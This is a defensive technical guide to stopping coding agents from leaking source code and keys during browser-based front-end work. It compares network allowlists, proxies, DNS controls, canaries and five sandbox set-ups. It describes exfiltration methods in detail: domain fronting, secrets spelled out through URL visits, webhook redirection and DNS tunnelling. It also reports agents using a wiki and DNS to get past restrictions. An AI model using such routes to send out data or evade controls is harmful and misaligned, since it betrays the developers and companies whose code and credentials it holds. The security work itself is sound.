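Some permitted hosts also forward requests to other hosts. In *Tracekit Box*, Ghosh (2026) describes a system that runs each agent job in a virtual machine and controls everything that leaves it. Ghosh warns that the Go programming language's public package proxy fetches material on the caller's behalf, so it can relay private data to a host that isn't permitted.

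Anthropic warns in Claude Code's documentation that allowing broad domains such as github.com can let data leave the sandbox, because by default the sandbox's proxy checks only the hostname a command requests.

This also makes domain fronting possible, which exploits networks that host many companies' sites on the same servers. A command opens an encrypted connection to an approved site, but the request inside names the attacker's site. If the hosting network routes traffic by the name inside the request, it delivers the request to the attacker. Many large networks now reject such mismatches, but the sandbox's proxy can't detect them.

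Developers can also widen the list of allowed domains without noticing. If a developer gives Claude Code lasting permission to read pages on a domain, the sandbox lets shell commands contact that domain too. An entry without a port number allows connections to every port on the host.

*Environment Steering* (2026), which proposes rules on where an agent's data may go, gives a more favorable view of destination lists. It argues that a list is sufficient if the user's own request names the destination, since private data then can't reach an attacker whatever the message contains. This is right when the destination is a particular account, such as a bank account or an email address. It would also work for a push if the rule named the company's repository instead of github.com. The proposal gives little protection for web pages, because it sets no limit when the request names no site, and developers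 seldom name one when they report a checkout bug.

### Limits on methods and exact addresses

Web requests normally use the GET method to fetch something and the POST method to submit something. Codex's cloud version can restrict the agent to GET and two similar methods, which stops it from posting a file to a form or pushing code over the web. The restriction also blocks legitimate pushes and ordinary queries to the many services that use POST for them. It need not affect the checkout form, because the browser submits the form to localhost.

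A proxy can enforce this limit only if it can read the HTTP method, which is encrypted along with the rest of the request. Codex also has a proxy for the developer's own machine that can allow, block or decrypt connections (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Network Proxy*). In its limited mode, this proxy blocks encrypted connections unless it can decrypt them.

Limiting which HTTP methods an agent can use still lets it put secrets in URLs, and doesn't guarantee that its requests are harmless, because a site may change something in response to a GET request. Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (September 2026) that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* concludes that companies can't treat nominally read-only access as a complete security boundary.

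A stricter rule allows only exact URLs. The page-reading tool in Claude's chat product was designed to open only URLs that the user had typed or a web search had returned. An injected instruction to append private data to a URL then fails even if the model follows it.

In July 2026, Willison (2026) described how Ayush Paul got around this rule. The tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site where he claimed that AI assistants had to identify their user by browsing an alphabetical directory. Claude followed one link per letter, and the sequence of visits revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages. As a result, Claude can't follow a link from one page of documentation to the next unless a search returns the second page or the user supplies it.

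A company can also permit some URL paths on a host and block others. *Avalon-M1* describes such rules, which allow downloads of trained models but block datasets. For a coding agent, a similar rule could limit github.com to the company's own repositories, though this requires decrypting the traffic.

### OpenAI's check for public addresses

In January 2026, OpenAI described a check that doesn't depend on trusting the site. It rejected lists of trusted sites partly because many reputable sites have redirects, which send a visitor on to another address. Checking only the original domain would miss the final destination.

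OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, built by a crawler that can't access users' conversations. The agent may automatically open any address in the index. For other addresses, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain a secret from it, and one with a newly added password won't be in the index.

An agent can still leak information through its choice of which public addresses to visit. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* explains that an attacker with 36 indexed pages can assign one to each letter and digit, then have the agent spell out a secret by visiting them in order. OpenAI's own paper acknowledges this weakness.

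A visit to one of N pages conveys at most log₂ N bits. A random key of 40 capital letters and digits contains about 207 bits, so sending it takes 40 visits with 36 pages, or 18 with 4,096. With 4,096 pages, a megabyte of source code would take roughly 670,000 visits. The check therefore protects a code base much better than it protects a key.

Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red suggests caching pages or preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. That would stop an attacker from reusing 36 pages, one for each possible character. But the attacker could prepare a separate page for each character in each position, which takes only 1,440 pages for a 40-character key.

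Rehberger also doubts that every product will adopt the check, because OpenAI left an earlier version out of its macOS and iOS apps. OpenAI says it uses the same mechanism in its Atlas browser and in Deep Research, its research agent.

The check suits an agent that reads published documentation. It works poorly for testing an unfinished site, because the site's pages aren't in any public index. Pages also generate addresses as they run, for example to look up a postcode, and developers would soon ignore the warnings if they got one for each address. Exempting the local site and its known services would prevent these warnings, but the company would then depend on an ordinary allowlist for them.

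### Decrypting the traffic

The agent's encrypted connection ends at a decrypting proxy, which reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. The company installs a certificate in the sandbox so that programs there accept the proxy in place of the site. Cloudflare (2026) sells sandboxes with this feature and creates a separate certificate authority for each one, so a key stolen from one sandbox can't be used to impersonate sites to another.

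The proxy can then stop domain fronting by comparing the inner and outer hostnames, and it can enforce rules about paths and methods. Ghosh's system can also check hostnames without decrypting traffic. It refuses a connection if the hostname in the opening TLS message differs from the one requested from the proxy. This catches some disguised connections, but not those that hide the attacker's hostname inside the encrypted request.

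Reading a request doesn't reveal whether its contents are private. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* notes that ordinary applications often encode values in URLs, so a filter that flags encoded text raises many false alarms. An agent can also encrypt the data before sending it. A decrypting proxy is therefore more useful for restricting requests to known accounts and paths than for recognising stolen code.

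This matters for the live card form because an attacker can open an account with the same payment provider. A hijacked agent could store stolen code in a text field of that account. A decrypting proxy could prevent this by rejecting requests that don't use the company's own test account.

Decryption often breaks development tools. oldeucryptoboi's *The Upstream Proxy* explains that Node, Python, Go and the download tool curl each decide separately which certificates to trust. If the company doesn't configure one of them, programs that rely on it can't connect. Apps that accept only a particular certificate will fail too.

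Claude Code's proxy doesn't filter the content of traffic, even when it decrypts that traffic to insert hidden credentials. Anthropic recommends a custom proxy for stronger guarantees, but Claude Code's own allowlist, approval prompts and local-address check don't apply to traffic sent through one. An administrator who expects them to still apply could end up with less protection.

### DNS, size limits and planted secrets

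A sandbox can block every web request and still leak data through DNS. Claw Times reports that the security company Check Point found this flaw in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI fixed it in February 2026. Ghosh cites a later case in which no attacker was involved and an OpenAI research agent in a training sandbox used DNS to reach an outside chatbot.

The solution is to have a proxy outside the sandbox do the DNS lookups, as Claude Code's sandbox does. Ghosh's proxy looks up an unlisted name only after both a person and the signing service, which approves each connection, have allowed it. By contrast, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container system Kubernetes, lets the agent contact the cluster's DNS server. If that server forwards queries for any name, data can still leak through them.

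Approving a domain with all its subdomains also approves made-up names under that domain, a gap that Trail of Bits used in agentic browsers. This gap matters most for services that let customers run their own DNS servers.

Attackers can also use DNS to reach the company's internal machines. In DNS rebinding, a domain resolves to a public address during the check and to a private one afterward. OpenAI says Codex's check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Ghosh's proxy avoids the problem by looking up the name once and connecting to the address it checked.

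Strict DNS rules can interfere with front-end work. Developers often give an unfinished site a name such as myapp.test that points to their own machine. Claude Code's sandbox proxy blocks such names even if they are on the allowlist, unless the developer also lists the address they point to. Programs that connect directly rather than through the proxy, including most database drivers, can't reach anything outside the sandbox.

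Size limits are much cruder. A cap on outgoing data could stop an agent from uploading a whole repository, but a 40-character key fits under any usable cap. The cap has to cover the whole session, or the agent can split the code into small requests. It may also block legitimate pushes that contain screenshots, so it makes most sense for hosts that should receive very little data, such as an address lookup service.

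A canary is a fake secret planted to reveal theft. For example, a company could put an unused key in the .env file and a distinctive string in the source code, then have its proxy block any request that contains either. An attacker who takes whole files will probably take a canary too. This seldom disrupts normal work, although the proxy has to let the string through when the agent pushes to the company's own repository.

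Ghosh's system gives the agent placeholders instead of real keys and uses them in much the same way. If a placeholder appears where it doesn't belong in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt. It also searches for the real key in five forms, including hexadecimal and base64.

An agent can defeat such a search by encrypting the text or sending it a few characters at a time. A thief who copies only the function they want may not copy a canary with it. Ghosh, the proxy's developer, tested an early version and confirmed that it blocks a secret in the wrong part of a request, but the tests don't measure how often a determined attacker would get through.

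### Why a browser's own address list is not enough

Playwright's MCP server lets a developer list the sites its browser may contact. Playwright's *Configuration* states that the list is "not a security boundary", because it doesn't affect redirects and someone can deliberately bypass it. Cursor's list of approved sites has the same gap.

Other traffic can also bypass a browser-level list. Pages can install service workers, which are background scripts that make their own requests. Playwright has a separate option to block them. WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in the browser, can send data without making a web request. The browser may contact its maker for updates and safety checks. The dev server is a separate program, and many dev servers forward requests or fetch images for the page.

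An agent with a shell can also start a second browser without the list. Nothing in the browser can prevent that.

Playwright's *Networking and Security* warns users never to browse untrusted content with the tool, because a page could escape the browser and run code on the machine. A checkout page with customer reviews and a third-party chat widget arguably counts as untrusted content. A company that tests such pages should therefore assume that the browser may be compromised and enforce limits on outbound connections outside it.

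Google's Chrome DevTools server also has an address allowlist, but whether it works depends on the browser version. In Classmethod's *I tried to use the Chrome DevTools MCP URL allowlist*, a developer couldn't use it with a hosted browser that reported its version as Chrome 145. The browser worked once the developer removed the allowlist option. The developer could still check which addresses the browser had visited, but noted that this can't stop a request that has already been sent.

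Routing the browser through a proxy is better, as long as the browser has no other route to the internet. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, states, "Proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment." The model can see and remove the settings that direct programs to the proxy, so the network itself has to reject connections that bypass it.

*Permission Denied* does this with a firewall rule that covers everything the agent's user account runs, including programs started by other programs. Docker blocks connections from its agent sandboxes that don't go through its web proxy, although the proxy doesn't inspect the contents of the traffic it carries. A firewall that lists IP addresses is less suitable for choosing the permitted sites, because outside services change their addresses. It works better as a backstop that allows traffic only to the proxy, which then checks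 hostnames.

For front-end tests, the browser, dev server and test runner should run inside the same container or virtual machine, with the proxy outside. The browser can then open the page under test on localhost without using the proxy. Every outside connection has to pass the proxy's check, whether it comes from a redirect, a service worker or the browser's updater. Blocking UDP, which WebRTC normally uses, keeps that traffic from bypassing the proxy. For ordinary pages, the browser falls back to connections the proxy can handle.

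*Permission Denied* tests its restrictions before each agent starts. Some probes try to get around the restrictions, such as by connecting to a numerical address or an unusual port, and others confirm that permitted operations still work. A company could add probes in which a local page redirects to a harmless unlisted site and a service worker tries to contact it. It should also run the checkout test under the restrictions before giving the agent the task, because a developer who discovers halfway through that the card form won't load is likely to switch them off.

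## Five set-ups for the same front-end task

The risk to a company's code from fixing the checkout bug can vary widely depending on where the agent and its browser run. All five set-ups let the agent reproduce the double order, change the code and confirm the fix in a browser. The comparison assumes that one product review on the page contains text that fools the model, and that one of the project's packages is malicious.

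Public bodies have published only general advice on such choices. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agentic AI with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies recommend never giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data, and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that would keep agents away from a private payment page. Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes a passage that is easier to apply, with advice to plan for unexpected behaviour, "prioritizing resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Most of the practical detail comes from the vendors' deployment guides.

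| Set-up | What remains of the lethal trifecta | What the hostile review could achieve | What the malicious package could achieve | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine, logged-in browser | All three parts | Theft of code, keys and data from signed-in sites | Theft of any file the developer can read | No test coverage, some time on prompts |
| Sandboxed shell, unsandboxed browser | All three parts | Theft of code through the browser | Theft of code through a script in the page | Little, though some tools need new settings |
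| Offline disposable machine | Private code and untrusted content | A bad fix, or hostile code hidden in it | The same, plus false test results | Tests of outside services, time to prepare the machine |
| Disposable machine with live test services | All three parts, with a narrow outbound path | Theft through a permitted service if the proxy's rules are loose | The same | Time to maintain the rules |
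| Separate web researcher, offline coding agent | All three across the team, but never in one agent | As on the offline machine, unless the coding agent can question the researcher | As on the offline machine | Time, and detail missing from the notes |

### A logged-in browser on the developer's machine

This set-up takes minutes to prepare and can test everything, including pages that only signed-in customers see. Claude Code can share the developer's Chrome login state, which lets it use any site where the developer is signed in. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* warns that the extension "is still risky" even with safety classifiers.

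Chrome may ask developers to let OpenAI's Codex extension read and change data on all websites, as well as the browsing history from all their signed-in devices. The checkout task rarely needs that much access. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends trying Codex's in-app browser first for local dev servers.

A hijacked agent could upload the code instead of fitting it into a web address, because Claude Code can attach up to 10 MB of local files to a form on a page. Recent versions refuse files whose names or folders suggest credentials, such as .env or anything in .ssh. The shop's source files have ordinary names, so this check doesn't protect them.

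Fewer approval checks may also apply than a developer expects. The Chrome extension normally checks whether the agent may use a site. In auto mode, it skips that check once the automatic reviewer has approved a browser action, unless the developer's rules block Claude from at least one site. When the check is skipped, one wrong approval by the reviewer is enough to let the agent act on a site it shouldn't use.

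The malicious package needs neither the browser nor the agent's cooperation, because the tests run it with the developer's own privileges.

### A sandbox around the shell but not the browser

The malicious package can leak source code despite a shell sandbox if it also runs in the browser as part of the page, as many front-end packages do. The sandbox confines the test runner and every program the test runner starts, but the package's code in the dev server can still read the shop's source code inside the sandbox and write it into the page. The package's script in the browser can then send that text to the attacker.

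The sandboxed program never contacts an outside server, and nobody has to fool the model. If the sandbox lets the dev server read the home folder, as Claude Code's does by default, the page could also contain SSH keys. Blocking the home folder limits the theft to the project's files, and only restricting the browser's network access prevents it.

The hostile review can leak code more simply, by getting the agent to open a web address that contains some of it.

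A developer can improve this set-up by putting the browser under the same limits. Anthropic publishes its sandbox as a separate program that can also wrap an MCP server, including one that controls a browser. This may take some adjustment, since browsers have their own sandboxes. Claude Code also has a setting that lets its Linux sandbox work inside Docker without extra privileges. Anthropic says this setting considerably weakens security, so developers should avoid it unless the container already provides enough isolation.

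The sandbox inconveniences the developer little. The test runner Jest may need an option that turns off Watchman, a program that watches files for changes, because Watchman doesn't work in the sandbox. Most other work continues as before, which helps explain why a team might stop here and believe it has solved the problem.

### An offline disposable machine

In this set-up, the repository, dev server, test runner and browser share a temporary container or virtual machine. The browser can reach only the dev server, and recorded responses replace outside services such as delivery pricing.

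A malicious package can steal source code during installation if the repository is already present and the internet is on. A package manager usually needs only the project's package list and lock file, which records exact versions, so a company can install the packages on a machine without the source code, cut the internet connection and then copy the code in. A malicious package would find little to steal during this installation except perhaps a token for the company's private registry.

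The agent still needs a connection to its model. Anthropic describes a container with no network interface that can reach the outside only through a socket connected to a proxy. The proxy can add the company's key for Anthropic's service, so the key never enters the container. It should accept only requests to the model and always use that key. A proxy that accepts any request to Anthropic would also allow file uploads, which could be used to send data out. Anthropic overlooked this route in one of its own products.

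GitHub Copilot's cloud agent comes close to this design by default. Its Playwright browser can open only pages hosted inside the agent's own environment. But GitHub's firewall doesn't cover that browser, so a redirect could get around the restriction if it relies on Playwright's address list. Network settings alone can't isolate Cursor's cloud agents quite this much. Even in the strictest mode, the agents can reach Cursor's own services and source control providers, and an attacker can have an account with a source control provider.

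Some hosted machines are also not fully disposable. Cursor keeps snapshots of a machine's disk until nobody has used them for 90 days, and customers can't delete them on demand. For business customers of Codex's cloud version, OpenAI shares an environment's cache among everyone with access to that environment. A malicious package that altered a snapshot or cache could affect later tasks. A team can avoid this by starting each task from an image it built before any agent or test ran. This need not be slow, since Firecracker, a lightweight virtual machine system, can start a machine in under 125 milliseconds, according to Anthropic's guide.

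Neither the hostile review nor the malicious package can send the source code directly out of this machine, but both can corrupt the agent's work. The review could lead the agent to add a line that steals card details from the live site, and the package could make a failing test appear to pass. This makes the finished change the most dangerous thing to leave the machine.

With this set-up, the developer can't test the real card form or sign-in. It also takes extra time, because somebody has to prepare the recordings and rebuild the machine for any new package. The set-up therefore makes more sense for a team that fixes many front-end bugs than for a single repair.

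### Live test services through a filtering proxy

With the offline machine, a team can't tell whether the payment provider's own script submits the form twice. To find out, the team can let the browser load the real form in the provider's test mode, but then the browser can send data out again.

The team should write the list of permitted services by hand. PromptArmor warns that Codex's preset list of common dependencies includes hosts that researchers have used to demonstrate leaks, and says those attacks still work. An entry can also be too broad. In GitHub Copilot's firewall, an entry for a domain also permits all its subdomains, but administrators can restrict an entry to one host and path. Cursor warns customers not to replace the exact storage host for its agents' screenshots with a wildcard, which would let an agent upload data to any Amazon storage bucket in the region.

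A hostile review could make the agent leak source code through the company's own test account with the payment provider, even if the attacker can't read that account. Many payment services can notify a web address chosen by the shop whenever a payment happens. If the test key can change that address, the agent could replace it with the attacker's and create a test payment with code in its description. The payment provider would then send the code to the attacker, while the only requests passing through the company's proxy would be to an approved host.

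The test key should therefore not have permission to change the account's settings. The proxy should allow only the requests the checkout makes, and only with the company's own key.

Short-lived credentials give an attacker less time to use a leaked key, but they don't prevent misuse during the session. Cursor's cloud agents can request signed identity tokens and present them to a cloud provider instead of storing a long-lived key. They request these tokens through a local socket, so a malicious package on the same machine may be able to request one too.

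This set-up has the best test coverage of the three that use disposable machines. For a handful of tests, though, it is safer to run them after review, without the agent.

### A separate agent for the web

Suppose the developer wants the fix to follow the payment provider's advice on repeated requests. Many providers accept a unique label with each payment request and ignore a second request with the same label. A research agent without access to the code can look up the label's name, maximum length and expiry time. It returns them in a fixed format to the coding agent, which runs on an offline machine.

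A hostile documentation page can't get source code from the research agent, but it could make the agent return a wrong value, such as an expiry time that is too long. The coding agent might then write a fix that passes every local test but fails in the live shop.

The danger grows if the coding agent can ask the researcher questions. A hostile product review could then make the coding agent hide source code in a question, and the researcher could send it to the web. Even a question limited to one of 1,000 package names and one of 100 error numbers can carry up to log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. A random key of 40 capital letters and digits contains about 207 bits, so leaking it would take 13 such questions. A limit of three questions would cap the leak at about 50 bits.

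The developer can close this path completely by writing the questions before the coding session begins, but this rules out any question that comes up during debugging.

For many teams, a search tool that uses stored results, such as Codex's default one, is an easier compromise. OpenAI still tells developers to treat the results as untrusted, and a company using Codex's tool has to accept that its queries go to OpenAI.

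### The details that decide whether a design holds

The browser should start with a fresh profile for every task. Codex's in-app browser has no access to the developer's cookies, extensions or existing tabs, but OpenAI says the browser doesn't support signed-in pages. To reproduce a bug that affects only signed-in customers, the team can use a separate test browser and a local page that signs in a made-up customer. A fresh profile protects accounts, but the EMBRACE flaws showed that it doesn't protect files.

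Moving the browser to another machine doesn't automatically protect the services on localhost. NVD's *CVE-2026-61613 Detail* describes a flaw in Cursor's cloud agents that let a hostile page connect to an unauthenticated service inside the agent's container, run code there and read the repository. Cursor fixed it on 31 March 2026. Before each session, a team should check which programs are accepting local connections and stop the ones it doesn't need. The rest, including development databases and debugging tools, should require authentication, as Microsoft advises after AutoJack. The browser needs access only to the dev server's port.

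Copying only part of the repository limits what a successful attack can steal. For the checkout bug, the agent needs the checkout page and the server code that creates orders, because either could cause the duplicate. It probably doesn't need the shop's pricing model or its warehouse software. Leaving out the git history also removes keys that developers committed and later deleted. But if the team leaves out too much, the agent may fix the button and miss the fault in the server.

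Anthropic's guide lists several sources of production secrets: .env files, cloud credentials, private key files and the .npmrc file, which can contain a package registry token. The database should contain invented orders instead of a copy of real ones. The agent's own login is also a secret. OpenAI warns that if the developer has turned off Codex's sandbox, a malicious project in a development container can steal anything available there, including Codex credentials.

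A team should review the agent's changes before any other software opens or runs them. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-48124* reports that in Cursor versions before 3.0.0, a settings file created by an agent could make the editor run commands outside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests an overlay filesystem, which stores the changes in a separate layer that a person can inspect, apply or discard.

GitHub builds several such checks into Copilot's cloud agent. A person has to review and merge its pull requests, and the developer who asked for the work can't approve it. By default, automated workflows don't run on the agent's code until someone with write access approves them. GitHub also scans the code for secrets and checks new packages for known malware. These scans can catch an API key left in a file, but not a harmful line that looks like ordinary shop code. GitHub hides comments from the agent if their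 writers don't have write access, but this doesn't block the product review, which the agent reads in the browser.

The proxy should log every request it receives, and the team should store the logs outside the agent's machine so that hostile code can't alter them. The logs are easiest to use with the offline machine, where any attempt to contact something other than the model should be investigated. With a logged-in browser, a leak can be hard to spot among thousands of normal requests. After a theft, the company can use the logs to identify which keys to replace. The logs also need protection, because the addresses in them may contain the stolen data.

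### Testing a set-up with a marker secret

A team can test its own set-up by planting marker secrets, called canaries, and trying to leak them. It can put one in a fake .env file, another in a source comment and a third in an environment variable. If one turns up outside the machine, the team knows where it leaked from.

The team also needs a receiving server and a domain of its own, so that nothing reaches a stranger if the test succeeds. The server should record web requests and DNS lookups, and its address must not be on the allowlist. A useful test then goes as follows:

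1. Run the probes on an unrestricted machine that contains only the markers. The receiving server should record them. If it doesn't, the probes are broken and later silence would mean nothing.
2. Move to the real set-up and run the same probes without the model. Try to send a marker from the shell, the browser and each connected tool.
3. Add a harmless test package. Have its code in the dev server write a marker into the page, and have its script in the browser request an image from the receiving server with the marker in the address.
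4. Put a product review on the local page that asks the agent to open an address containing a marker, then give the agent the ordinary checkout task.
5. Search for all the markers in the server's records, the proxy's log, the code changes, the pull request and any screenshots. Include common encodings such as base64.

Running the probes without the model matters because a model that refuses the request can hide an open route. Codex has a command that runs other commands in its sandbox, with an option on macOS to log what the sandbox blocked. This command tests only the shell's limits, so the browser needs its own probe.

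For the fourth step, a team can adapt an example from OpenAI's documentation, in which a bug report asks the agent to run a command that sends the latest commit to an outside server. The team can reword the bug report as a product review and replace the server's address with one of its own.

The fourth step tests both the model and the containment, and the team should record the two results separately. If the agent tries to open the address, the model has failed to resist the text, even if the proxy blocks the request. An agent that ignores the review in all 20 attempts could still obey it up to about 14% of the time, so a clean result does not justify relaxing the network limit.

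The set-up with live services needs one more probe. The team opens a second test account with the payment provider and uses that account's key to try to store a marker there. The proxy should refuse the request even though it allows traffic to the provider's host.

Afterwards, the team should delete the planted review and test package so that another agent doesn't pick them up. It should repeat the probes whenever the harness, browser or proxy changes, because an update can change which tools a limit covers.
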